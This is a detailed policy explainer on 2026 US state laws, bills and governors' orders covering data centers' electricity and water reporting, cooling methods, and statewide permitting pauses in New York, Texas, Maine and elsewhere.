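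Arizona's HB 2756 (2026) requires utilities classed as public power entities to file quarterly reports on new customers with an "extra-high load factor", meaning very steady demand, which data centers often have. Quarterly reports should reveal new demand sooner than California's annual ones. But according to ION Analytics' summary, the rule applies only to new customers of public power entities, so the reports wouldn't cover every data center in the state.

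In August 2026, New Jersey Governor Sherrill signed a law requiring data center operators to report their power use. An earlier reporting bill, SB 4293, was vetoed in 2025. Sherrill proposed reporting again in her May 2026 framework, but the framework did not legally require it.

Virginia also requires its utility commission to investigate by March 2027 how utilities predict power demand (HB 892, 2026). Operators' reports can only partly help with this, since much of the predicted demand comes from data centers that don't exist yet.

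### Trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements

Developers object that their electricity use is commercially sensitive. A competitor who knows a data center's power draw can estimate its computing capacity, and monthly figures could show how fast the company is adding more. Industry opponents of AB 1577 also argued that no other industry in California had to report every month, and that collecting the data would be difficult in buildings with many tenants.

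Such arguments had been influential in California in 2025. An electricity-disclosure bill went to the state Senate's suspense file, where appropriations committees often quietly halt bills (CalMatters, 2025). Newsom also objected to "rigid reporting requirements about operational details" when he vetoed that year's water-reporting bill, according to Bisnow.

Supporters reply that the state can't plan a grid without knowing what is connected to it. Assemblymember Diane Papan said, "You cannot manage what you cannot measure" (Liou, 2026, *Bay Area lawmakers push data center transparency, send bills to Newsom*). Bauer-Kahan told a reporter in an email published by GovTech that she wanted data centers in California but that "we need to know that our grid can support the new load".

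Existing records are poor, which supports their case. Bridges's team at the University of Virginia reviewed more than 700 federal, state and local policies and found no national register of data centers' energy and water use. Utilities often treat a customer's demand as confidential, and until recently many local governments classified data centers as warehouses or general industrial buildings.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason not to publish the figures than to withhold them from a regulator, and the final version of AB 1577 treats the two separately. CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026) shows that earlier drafts would have let owners seek an exemption from *reporting* data whose disclosure would jeopardize trade secrets. The final law lets operators claim an exemption only from *disclosure*, so the state's planners should get the figures even when they are withheld from the public.

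It is less clear how much the public will learn about a particular building's energy use. The Energy Commission can publish only anonymous, combined figures. The law also forbids state and local officials from revealing energy data for "a specific data center customer", but it doesn't define that phrase. It could mean the data center itself, which is a customer of the utility, or a company that rents space inside it. If it means the tenant, a city could perhaps disclose the building's expected total. AB 1577 also leaves other disclosure laws in force, and SB 887 ends exemptions from environmental review for most private data centers, so residents may find a project's expected energy use in its environmental report.

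Secrecy often begins before any of these reports are due. A developer may ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement before revealing which company will use the site or how much power and water the project needs. Officials can then spend months negotiating over a project they can't describe to residents. In Botetourt County, Virginia, the public learned only after a legal fight that a proposed Google data center might use 2 million to 8 million gallons of water a day, according to Bridges. In St. Charles, Missouri, a dispute over such an agreement contributed to a project's cancellation.

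Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy at this stage. Landowners may raise their prices if they know a large technology company is buying, and a rival might try to get the site first. Those reasons mostly disappear once the developer controls the land, so a state could allow a short confidentiality period that ends before the public hearing.

By June 2026, legislators in New Jersey (A2774), Wisconsin (SB 969) and Oklahoma (SB 1619) had proposed requiring disclosure of project details. If signed, Delaware's SB 312 would ban nondisclosure agreements for large projects. Pennsylvania's ban applies only to state agencies under the governor, so a township can still sign a nondisclosure agreement. A ban would let officials share what a developer has told them, though some developers might tell officials less until they have to file an application.

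## What do state rules require about water?

Most state water laws for data centers require water use to be measured and reported. A few attach conditions to a water permit, and two states, Idaho and Oklahoma, restrict a cooling method. None sets a maximum number of gallons. *Thirst for Data*, Anderson and Stellato's University of Colorado report on state water bills, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency said in June 2026 it would not set national standards for data centers. That leaves water rules largely to states and local water suppliers.

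### How cooling uses water

Evaporative cooling usually takes place in a cooling tower. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters. The tower needs somewhat more water than that because evaporation leaves salts behind, and the operator has to flush them out.

Operators express water use as liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computing equipment. A rate of 1.8 is a plausible assumption for a data center that relies on evaporation all year. If its computers draw a steady 100 MW, they use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the data center would use about 1.58 billion liters of water, or 417 million gallons. A data center that cools with outside air in winter would use less.

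Many developers promise "closed-loop" cooling instead, but this does not guarantee low water use, as Bean (2026) explained to New Mexico legislators in *Water and Datacenters*. In a closed loop, liquid circulates past the servers in a sealed pipe and carries the heat away, but something still has to cool the liquid. Dry cooling, in which fans blow air over a radiator, needs little water once the system is full. But if the pipe runs to an evaporative tower, the tower can use as much water as before.

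| Cooling for a steady 100 MW of computing | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Gallons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative all year | 1.8 (assumed) | 417 million |
| Closed loop with an evaporative tower | 1.8 (assumed) | 417 million |
| Limit in Colorado's failed SB 26-102 | 0.4 | 93 million |
| Limit for expanded sites in an Iowa bill, HF 2001 | 0.2 | 46 million |
| Closed loop with dry cooling | Close to zero | Mostly occasional top-ups |

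Dry cooling uses more electricity because air carries heat away less effectively than evaporation does. Fans and chillers have to work harder, especially on hot afternoons when the grid may already be short of power. Anderson and Stellato note that water is also cheaper than energy for many operators, so those operators choose evaporative cooling.

Dry cooling saves water at the data center but uses more electricity, and many power plants evaporate water to generate it. If dry cooling needed an extra 10 MW on average, and the plants supplying it evaporated 2 liters per kilowatt-hour, they would use about 46 million gallons a year, while the data center would save 417 million. In this hypothetical example, dry cooling saves a lot of water overall, but the owner has a larger power bill and a town near the power plant may have less water.

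### Data centers beside other water users

American data centers directly used 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to Anderson and Stellato. Generating their electricity consumed about another 211 billion gallons. Estimates of future use differ widely. Anderson and Stellato cite a projection of 32.8 billion gallons of direct use by 2028, while Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of 60 billion to 110 billion by 2030.

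Data centers directly consume little water compared with other industries. In Virginia, the industry cites state reports that put its share of all water withdrawals below 0.5%, according to WVTF's *New Virginia law requires data center water usage be made public* (2026). That figure may understate the industry's effect on rivers. Some large users return most of the water they withdraw, but evaporative data centers don't, so the industry's share of *consumption* could be higher.

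In the small town of The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers consumed roughly 550 million gallons of water in 2025, nearly 40% of the town's total. Residents also depend on the water for farming and fishing.

The 100 MW evaporative data center in the table would use an average of 1.14 million gallons of water a day, as much as 3,800 households using 300 gallons each. That would add about 1% to demand in a city that supplies 100 million gallons a day, and 38% in a town that supplies 3 million. Statewide percentages are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular project is a problem.

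The Water Foundation, which supports letting communities pause or block projects, reports that two-thirds of data center construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress. It also reports that municipal systems supply 97% of data centers' water. A state rule that covers only private wells and river intakes could therefore miss most of the water data centers use.

### Reporting in Utah and Virginia

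Utah's HB 76, which took effect on 6 May 2026, imposes reporting duties on data center operators. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (2026), covers data centers that withdraw at least 75 acre-feet of water a year (about 24 million gallons) and have at least 10,000 square feet of floor space. A data center must meet both thresholds to be covered, although the Western States Water Council's *State Legislative Approaches to Data Centers* (2026) joins them with "or". The reporting duties apply only to data centers that begin operating on or after 1 July 2026.

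The law spreads its duties over the life of a project:

1. Before a city or county approves the land use, it must notify the state's water rights and water quality divisions and the local water provider.
2. Between 90 and 360 days before construction, the operator must tell the water provider how much it expects to need. It must also send the state an estimate of its annual withdrawals and any plans to treat or reuse water.
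3. Once the data center is running, the operator must report its actual withdrawals by 1 July each year, along with its efforts to save water and prevent pollution.
4. The state must publish the withdrawals for each data center by 1 September.

Utah's law is unusually open because the state publishes figures for individual buildings. Residents will be able to compare a developer's predicted water use with the data center's actual use. Operators can keep their conservation measures and discharge plans confidential, in which case the state publishes only combined, anonymous information by county.

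The deadline for giving the water provider the operator's figures depends on when construction starts, so a council could approve the land use before the provider has seen them. After receiving the figures, the provider can judge whether the project's needs are "compatible" with the location, but the law sets no consequence if they aren't.

HB 76 also exempts a data center from the annual report if the state engineer already requires it to report water data under another law, even if that other report covers less. The fine for not reporting is at most $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, and begins only after the state has warned the operator. That is very little for a company spending billions of dollars on a campus. An unsuccessful Illinois bill would have allowed fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

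Virginia's HB 496 and its companion SB 553 require water suppliers to report the water they provide to data centers. Virginia already required anyone who withdrew more than 10,000 gallons a day, other than for irrigating crops, to file an annual report by 31 January. The Virginia State Water Control Board's *Water Withdrawal Reporting* (2026), the regulation that carries out the new law, requires suppliers to include the monthly amounts in that report. The change applies from 1 January 2027. Read literally, that includes the report due that month, which covers water used in 2026.

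The supplier reports one total for all its data center customers, so readers can't tell how much water each one uses unless the supplier serves only one. Virginia still treats figures for specific facilities as trade secrets, according to WHRO's *New regulations beef up data centers' required water use reporting in Virginia* (2026).

The data center category includes only facilities with a state air permit. Suppliers must also report drinking water separately from reclaimed water, meaning treated wastewater or other water unfit to drink. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 496* (2026) forbids the state from combining the two in public reports. Separate figures should help residents, because a data center that cools with treated wastewater isn't competing with them for drinking water. They also help companies that have paid for reclaimed water systems and want credit for them.

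Water utilities objected that they don't sort their customers this way. Henrico County reads its meters over eight weeks, so it can't easily produce monthly totals, and the law lets suppliers report by quarter if they have no monthly data. Quarterly figures could hide a very dry August, which is when planners most need to know. (Ten of Virginia's 11 drought-monitoring zones had been under a drought warning since May, WHRO reported in late June.)

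New Jersey's August law probably gives regulators more information about water use on hot days than Nebraska's LB 1010 does. SB 3379, the New Jersey bill awaiting the governor's signature that summer, required operators to report their total and peak daily water use, the water's source and any agreement with a public water system. LB 1010 requires data centers of 10 MW or more to report their water and electricity use every year, according to the Western States Water Council.

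These reports will be hard to combine because Utah measures withdrawals, Virginia measures what suppliers deliver, and New Jersey's bill measured the water entering a data center. None of these measures how much water evaporates. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the technology to manage the problem exists but standard measurements are missing. The first state reports seem likely to confirm that standard measurements are missing.

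### Planning and payment in California

A water supplier needs to know a data center's peak daily water use as well as its annual use, because pipes, pumps and treatment plants have to meet demand on the hottest day. If the 100 MW data center evaporated water only on the 120 hottest days and used dry cooling otherwise, it would use about 137 million gallons a year, or 375,000 gallons a day on average. But on each of those 120 days it would need 1.14 million gallons, about three times the average.

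California's AB 2619, one of the seven September laws, is meant to get that information to suppliers before a data center opens. The June version, which Anderson and Stellato reproduce, would have required an owner to give its water supplier an estimate before applying for a business license or permit. The estimate would have covered the source of the water and expected use on the maximum day, in the maximum month and in an average year. A knowingly false statement would have been perjury.

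Later amendments may have changed some details, but Bean's October summary of California's new laws still listed maximum daily and average use. The June version also required an owner renewing its license to report actual use, including water withdrawn to generate its electricity. Few state bills mention that indirect use.

AB 2619 also makes suppliers include data centers in their annual assessments of supply and demand and in their plans for shortages, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026). A supplier can then work out in advance which customers would have to cut back in a drought, and by how much. The law doesn't itself make a data center use less water. (AB 1577, a separate September law, lost its water-reporting provisions before it passed.)

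AB 2469 affects projects more directly. It bars local governments from approving a new or expanded data center unless the developer discloses its water plans and pays the full cost of any new pipes, treatment or storage the project needs, according to KALW's *Lawmakers approve new requirements for data centers* (2026). This is similar to the electricity rules that charge data centers for substations and power lines. If a town of 10,000 households had to build a $40 million treatment plant for one data center and split the cost evenly, each household would pay $4,000.

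A supplier that is paid for construction may still have to maintain an oversized plant if the data center closes, and the payment can't refill an aquifer that has run low. According to the Western States Water Council, the version of AB 2469 pending in June would have banned data centers in critically overdrafted groundwater basins unless developers proved they would have no net effect on the local supply. In September, KALW reported only disclosure and payment requirements, so the ban may have been removed before the final vote.

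Martin (2026) reported in September, in *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*, that Texas state planners wanted to know how much water data centers were using but first had to find out how to reach the operators. Oklahoma legislators considered a public directory of data centers' water use in HB 3394, but the bill failed.

### Permits in Minnesota and Florida

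A state that requires a permit can refuse the water or attach conditions before anyone uses it. Minnesota's HF 16 (2025) adds a special review for data centers whose new or additional consumptive use would exceed 100 million gallons a year. The review also applies when an existing permit holder, such as a city, intends to supply a data center with more than that amount, so a developer can't avoid it simply by buying from the city.

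The state must ensure that the project adequately protects public health, safety and welfare, that it deals with conflicts between water users under existing rules, and that conservation measures are "reasonably considered". The law's examples of these measures include closed-loop systems, reclaimed water and recycling water before discharge. An applicant that seriously studied a closed loop and rejected it as too expensive would apparently still meet the conservation requirement.

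If the request involves groundwater, officials may require a test of the aquifer, typically by pumping a well and measuring how nearby water levels change. Minnesota also lets its natural resources department ask developers for information before they apply, including expected water use on the day of highest demand, according to Caltech's collection of state bills. A developer who learns early that an aquifer is too small can change the cooling system or the site at little cost.

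Under Florida's SB 484 (2026), a large data center can get a water allocation only if the use is reasonable, doesn't interfere with existing legal uses and is consistent with the public interest. The state must also hold a hearing before it approves the permit.

Florida must require applicants to use reclaimed water instead of some or all of the fresh water they request when a suitable supply reaches the property line and using it is technically, environmentally and economically feasible. Anderson and Stellato write in their heading that the state "may" require it, but the statute they quote uses "shall". An applicant seeking at least 100,000 gallons a day must also list all its water sources and losses, and submit a conservation plan that includes recycling cooling water before discharging it.

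The number of data centers these rules affect depends heavily on how the centers cool their servers. The table shows the computing load that would reach each state's threshold, first at the assumed evaporative rate and then at Colorado's proposed limit.

| Rule | Threshold in gallons a year | Load at 1.8 liters | Load at 0.4 liters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah: reporting | 24 million withdrawn | 6 MW | 26 MW |
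| Florida: detailed application | 36.5 million | 9 MW | 39 MW |
| Minnesota: conservation review | More than 100 million consumed | 24 MW | 108 MW |

With evaporative cooling, even a fairly small data center would reach Minnesota's threshold. The size needed is somewhat above 24 MW, since part of the 1.8 liters drains away and doesn't count as consumption. A dry-cooled campus of several hundred megawatts might never reach it. That seems sensible for a water law, and it gives developers some reason to choose a system that uses less water. Because water use depends on the cooling system, an electricity threshold such as Nebraska's 10 MW can require the same report from a data center that uses little water as from one that uses a lot.

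### Limits on cooling in Idaho and Oklahoma

Idaho's HB 895 comes closest to a ban on evaporative cooling. The Idaho Legislature's *Limitations on consumptive use* (2026) provides that data centers beginning construction on or after 1 July 2026 "may not use water for cooling purposes as a consumptive use". Most developers could probably avoid this restriction because it exempts water from a municipal, water district, or water and sewer district system.

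The rule has no minimum number of gallons. It applies only to cooling, so it doesn't restrict water for toilets or landscaping. Existing data centers can continue as before. A system that takes water from a river, warms it and returns all of it seems to comply, because that use isn't consumptive, though the discharge might need other permits.

The most important part of Idaho's ban is its exception for public water systems. If Idaho's data centers follow the national pattern, in which municipal systems supply 97% of the industry's water, the ban affects only a small share of likely projects. Idaho would forbid an evaporative data center with its own well but allow an identical one on the city main, even though both would evaporate the same amount of water.

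There is still a case for distinguishing between public suppliers and private wells. A public supplier can refuse a request it can't meet, charge for new pipes and consider its other customers, while a private well in a rural area may draw directly on the aquifer that neighboring farms use. Some public suppliers already set strict terms. Aurora Water, near Denver, refuses to serve the large users with the highest water use and lowest efficiency, although it also invites developers to negotiate over ways to qualify.

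The second part of Idaho's law could matter more in the long run. Like most western states, Idaho generally gives priority to whoever first put water to use, and a newcomer needs a state-approved right to take more. HB 895 includes findings that data centers' water use conflicts with the local public interest and with water conservation, according to the Western States Water Council's *Data Centers*. The legislature intends the director of the state's water department to consider those findings when a data center seeks a new right or asks to transfer an existing one. Anderson and Stellato think other western states could copy this approach, but note that it may do little where data centers use water a city already has the right to take.

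Oklahoma's SB 259 classifies using groundwater to cool a data center as "waste" unless the facility has closed-loop technology that consumes little water, according to the Western States Water Council. The law also gives the state's water board more authority to investigate and limit groundwater depletion. Because the technology must consume little water, a closed loop attached to an evaporative tower shouldn't qualify. The council's summary includes no exception for city water systems, so where a city pumps groundwater, Oklahoma's rule may be harder to avoid than Idaho's.

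Legislatures have mostly rejected anything stricter. Arizona's HB 2467 and HB 2820 would have capped water for cooling, but critics said a rigid cap ignored the state's extreme summer heat. The objection has some merit, because a data center that reached its cap in July would have to switch to dry cooling just as air conditioners were pushing up demand for electricity. An annual average or an emergency exception could address this, but either would make it easier to use more water when rivers are low.

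Kansas's SB 531 would have banned new data centers of 10 MW or more in counties that had declared a drought emergency in the previous three years. It failed, as did a separate Kansas bill to require closed-loop cooling. Vermont's H. 727 would have required closed-loop cooling or an equally water-efficient system, but the governor vetoed it.

### How many states have a water law

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) reportedly counted about 100 bills and resolutions on data centers and water in 39 states over 2025 and 2026. Most were proposals. Bills requiring operators to regularly report their energy and water use first appeared in 2025, according to slides that NCSL's McWard presented in Vermont. E&E News' *States push to end secrecy over data center water use* found that at least eight states considered water-reporting bills that year, and that both parties had supporters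 and skeptics.

Eleven of the 23 states with a law on siting, power or water now have at least one provision on water. Seven were already fairly clear cases. The other four are Florida, which has permit rules, Nebraska and Pennsylvania, which have reporting requirements, and Oklahoma, which has a groundwater law. The evidence is weakest for Kansas, because the Western States Water Council's summary of the conditions for the state's tax break lists investment, jobs and electricity rates but not water.

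### The Utah and Wyoming orders

The governors of Utah and Wyoming issued orders on data centers within a week of each other, both numbered 2026-03. Utah's has the stricter language. The Utah Governor's Office's *Establishing a Higher Bar for Data Center Development in Utah* (2026), dated 29 May, directs state agencies to protect the Great Salt Lake and other water resources by "ensuring that water consumption is not increased".

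Taken literally, that would require every new data center covered by the order to consume no water, or to offset its use by getting another user to consume less. A developer might offset its use by buying a farm's water right and no longer irrigating the land. The lake would be no worse off if the data center consumed no more than the farm had.

But the order doesn't require developers to do this. It applies to state agencies, not to cities approving projects. Asked about the agencies' powers, Governor Spencer Cox acknowledged that the order "doesn't give them additional authority", but said it did give them an opportunity to consider other issues, such as getting water to the lake (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). Agencies can use the principle where they already have discretion, but they would need some other law to reject a permit that met every existing standard.

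Wyoming's order of 3 June requires less. Governor Mark Gordon told agencies to "encourage" technology and practices that minimize water use, including cooling suited to the state's semi-arid climate, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Gordon Orders 'Responsible' Data Center Development In Wyoming* (2026). An agency could comply by recommending dry cooling, even if the developer then chose an evaporative tower. Wyoming legislators had already rejected HB 90, which would have given the state engineer $500,000 to study how much water data centers and carbon capture consume, so agencies may have to advise developers without much local data.

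## What happens when a state itself pauses data centers?

In the summer of 2026, New York and Texas each paused one of the approvals that large data centers need, on instructions from their governors. New York stopped reviewing certain environmental permits, and Texas stopped approving connections to the grid.

### New York's bill

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the Responsible Data Center Development Act at the start of June, according to the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026). Both houses passed it on 4 June, in the final hours of the session. The Senate voted 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Both majorities are just above the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto.

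The bill's one-year pause covers permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC). The Rockefeller Institute reported that an earlier proposal had called for three years. The bill would let projects already under construction continue and would allow existing permits to be renewed or modified, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

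Much of the bill would outlast the pause. It would set labor and renewable-energy requirements for data centers as small as 5 MW and require large ones to fund programs in their local communities. Developers would also have to hold public hearings and tell residents how much energy and water a project would use.

The bill's timetable may have a flaw. The Rockefeller Institute says the state's study of data centers would be due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, at least six months after the pause had ended. (The institute cites an earlier bill number, so the text that passed may differ.)

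### The order that took effect instead

New York's current pause comes from Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 of 14 July, not from the bill. Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* reported that she had signed the bill, but *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reported that it was still awaiting her decision on 2 September.

| | The bill (A11560/S10642) | Executive Order 62 |
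|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center paused | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What stops | DEC permits for new data centers | DEC's work on discretionary permits for new or expanded data centers |
| Who can continue | Projects already under construction | Projects whose applications DEC had found complete before the order |
| When the pause ends | After one year | When the state finishes an environmental study |

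Officials can refuse a "discretionary" permit or attach conditions to it, but they must grant other permits if the applicant meets a fixed list of requirements. The order can delay permits for air pollution, wetlands, water and stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). It doesn't cover local government permits.

DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) calls the order narrower than the bill, which is true of its size threshold. The bill's pause would apply to a 30 MW data center, while the order's would not. But the order can stop projects that the bill would allow. If a developer had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in June but hadn't finished its air permit application, the bill would let the project continue because construction had begun, while the order would put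 the application on hold.

Both measures exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The order's exemption covers quantum computing, biomedical research and Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

Several well-known proposals are large enough to be affected. The Rockefeller Institute describes a 635 MW project near Massena, 300 MW projects in Lysander and Tonawanda, a 200 MW project in Ilion and a 180 MW project in Albany. The Massena plan includes 316 diesel generators, which would almost certainly need a state air permit. Whether the order stops a project depends on which permits the project needs and how far its applications had progressed by mid-July.

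### What New York must do during the pause

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, the staff agency for the state's utility regulator, finishes a generic environmental impact statement. This study of data centers as a type of project covers their energy and water use, air pollution, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The department must take public comments and hold a hearing. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), agencies will then use the statement when they assess individual projects.

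The order does not limit the pause to a year, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. Hochul said the study would take about a year, and many reports described the pause as lasting "up to" a year. If the study takes two years, the pause will too, unless the governor changes the order.

The order does set dates for some related work:

- **Mid-September 2026.** The state's economic development agency had to publish a framework to help towns negotiate benefits such as local hiring and infrastructure. The Department of Public Service had to form a working group on grid connections.
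- **31 December 2026.** The department must hold a technical conference on connecting large loads.
- **12 February 2027.** It must publish a white paper proposing how to deal with them.

The department must also consider a "Grid Acceleration Fund", which could require data centers to pay for grid improvements in advance and contribute to an insurance pool. The pool would presumably cover equipment left unused when a project fails. DEC must review whether it needs new rules on data centers' water use.

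### Where New York stood in December

The study had no deadline, and by early December there was no sign that the state had finished it or that Hochul had lifted the pause. She won re-election in November, so there will be no new governor in January to withdraw the order.

The bill also appeared to be undecided. New York governors take up bills in batches after the session, and Hochul had until about the end of the year to act on the rest, according to *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (Lewis, 2026). She finished a batch of 61 in late November, signing 40 and vetoing 21. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reported that she agreed to sign at least five of them in return for the legislature's promise to amend the law the next year. She could seek a similar deal on the data center bill, perhaps raising its 20 MW threshold to match her order. If she vetoes the bill in late December,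 the legislature will have almost no time to override her before its two-year term ends.

A developer could also challenge the order in court. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several unsettled questions, including whether a governor can suspend permit reviews by order and whether this order creates new rules without the usual rulemaking process. Developers who have spent heavily may argue a "vested right" to continue under the old rules. The pause covers only incomplete applications, which probably helps the state because those applicants have less ground to claim they were owed a permit.

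### Texas's pause on grid connections

Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the pause on 3 August 2026. It lasts until the state's utility commission and ERCOT have audited all data centers seeking to connect to the grid, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, and Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*.

Texas had far more interconnection requests than its grid could serve. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) puts the total at an estimated 474 gigawatts. That is more than five times ERCOT's record demand of about 85 gigawatts, set in 2023. In June, the commission had approved rules for "Batch Zero", a process for studying a first group of large projects together, but Abbott's order delayed it.

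Developers have to disclose a project's ownership, financing, water use and effects on the community. Those who don't could be refused a connection, according to Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. ERCOT had already planned to audit some projects, but Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements.

The number of projects in the audit was uncertain for some time. In mid-August, ERCOT officials told the commission that the audit would cover 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with a combined demand of 200 gigawatts (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). A week later, ERCOT said it might collect information from more than 400 large and medium-sized power users (Weber 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). The 200 gigawatts is less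 than half of the estimated total, so many requests may be at too early a stage to audit.

No new law supports the Texas pause. Abbott worked through the utility commission, which oversees ERCOT and whose members the governor appoints. The commission's authority to regulate large connections under SB 6, the 2025 law, is probably the firmest legal basis for the audit. It is less clear that a governor's instruction alone would justify refusing a developer who had met every existing requirement.

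ERCOT aimed to finish by December. As of December 5, there were no reports that it had finished or that Texas had resumed approvals. Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor, will replace Abbott in January. The legislature also returns that month and could write the audit's requirements into law or end the pause.

### Stopping a connection and stopping a building permit

A building permit allows construction but doesn't connect the finished building to the grid. A developer with local permission in Texas could therefore keep building during Abbott's pause, and one with enough gas turbines on site might never need the grid.

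How much time a developer loses depends on what the state pauses. Suppose a data center needs 24 months to build and must have its connection approved by month 18. If a four-month pause on connections begins in month two, the project can still open on time, provided it gets approval by the deadline. A four-month pause on building permits before construction starts would delay the opening by four months.

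In practice, a connection pause can still stop construction, because lenders are reluctant to finance a building that may have no power, and a developer may not want to order servers for it. The pause is most disruptive for a project that is nearly finished and waiting to be connected.

New York's pause differs from both because a developer may have a building permit and a promised grid connection but still lack a state environmental permit. A project that needs no discretionary DEC permit can go ahead with local approval, however much power it uses. "Statewide moratorium" is therefore a little misleading for New York. It is also misleading for Texas, because ERCOT's grid doesn't cover the whole state.

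### The vetoes in Maine and Vermont

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide pause on data centers. The House held its final vote on the bill, LD 307, on 8 April 2026 and the Senate on 14 April, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). The bill would have paused data centers of 20 MW or more while a new council studied electricity demand and how to protect residents from higher rates.

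Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April because it did not exempt a data center planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She had said before the final Senate vote that the project had to be exempt, but an amendment to exempt it failed. At the time of the veto, she said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one with the exemption.

The legislature did not override her veto. An override in Maine takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and Democrats alone were well short of that. Most Republicans had opposed the bill, although a few in the House supported it, so an override would have needed many members to change their votes.

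Vermont's H. 727, the bill that would have required water-saving cooling, also ended with a veto. Overriding it required the same two-thirds vote, and Vermont's Democrats had lost their supermajority in the 2024 election. Trackers differ on whether to call H. 727 a moratorium bill. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, reported in July that only Maine's and New York's moratorium bills had reached a governor, which excludes H. 727. The Rockefeller Institute lists a different Vermont bill, S. 205, which would have paused data centers of at least 100 MW until 2030.

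### Bills that never reached a governor

Lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by mid-July, Long and Webb reported, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. The Rockefeller Institute had found 14 by 8 June. Apart from Maine's and New York's, none on its list had got further than being introduced:

| State and bill | Smallest data center covered | When the pause would end |
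|---|---|---|
| Georgia HB 1059 | No minimum | December 2028 |
| Maryland HB 120 | No minimum | No date given |
| Michigan HB 5594, HB 5595 | No minimum | April 2027 |
| Minnesota HB 4888, SB 4298 | 100 MW | After a state report, and no earlier than July 2027 |
| New Hampshire HB 1265 | No minimum | After one year |
| Oklahoma SB 1488 | 100 MW | November 2029 |
| Pennsylvania HB 2533 | 25 MW | After three years |
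| South Carolina H. 5526 | 5 MW | When the legislature adopts an oversight framework |
| South Dakota SB 232 | 50 MW | 30 June 2027 |
| Vermont S. 205 | 100 MW | 2030 |
| Virginia HB 1515 | 1 MW | When utilities have met all connection requests, or July 2028 |
| Wisconsin SB 1061, AB 1099 | 100 MW | When operators meet certain conditions |

Most of these bills died because the session ended before a chamber voted on them. Michigan's legislature is in session until late December, but even if it passed its bill then, the pause would last only about four months.

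Some of the proposed pauses would have been hard to end. South Carolina's would have continued until legislators agreed on a "comprehensive oversight framework", so a deadlock could have kept it in force for years. Virginia's would have made new data centers wait until utilities cleared every outstanding request, but it set a final date.

Four of these states, Maryland, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia, passed a law on data centers' electricity costs in the same year. That probably reduced some of the pressure to pause data centers. A legislator worried about household bills could vote to make data centers pay for their own substations without voting against construction jobs.

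### The case for a statewide pause

Supporters of a pause say states need time to write rules before developers build. New York had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in its grid queue in May 2026, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper. *Will Governor Hochul Hit the Pause Button on Data Centers*, from the New York advocacy group NYPIRG, puts proposed demand at more than 11 gigawatts, about one and a half times the demand of all the state's households.

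These figures are good evidence that regulators have a lot to review, but weaker evidence of how much developers will build, since some requests are duplicates or speculative. Even if only a tenth of New York's 12 gigawatts went ahead, that would be 1,200 MW, or 24 data centers of 50 MW each. A state can set the terms for those data centers more easily before it approves them.

The environmental law group Earthjustice makes a related argument in *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*, where its New York advocate says one in four New Yorkers already can't afford their energy bills. The figure shows that many households have little room for an increase, but it predates most of the proposed data centers, so it isn't evidence that the centers would raise bills.

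A statewide pause can also keep towns from competing for projects. In May, the town board in Lysander adopted a six-month halt after more than 350 residents came to a meeting to oppose a 300 MW project. A developer facing a local halt can try the next town, which may offer easier terms to win the tax revenue, but a statewide pause applies there too. New York's order only partly solves this problem, because towns can still grant local permits and compete to be first in line when state reviews resume.

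### The case against

Opponents of a pause warn that investment will go elsewhere. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected projects at $10 billion, but halted projects aren't necessarily lost. If all the work resumed after a year, the harm would come from the delay, and it could still be considerable for workers and towns that had counted on the projects.

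Developers of the Ilion project, on part of a former Remington Arms factory site, promised more than 274 permanent jobs and 1,000 construction jobs, by their own estimate. Jay had lost a paper mill. A town with an empty factory has an obvious reason to want a data center now, and a single statewide rule doesn't account for that. Mills based her veto on much the same point.

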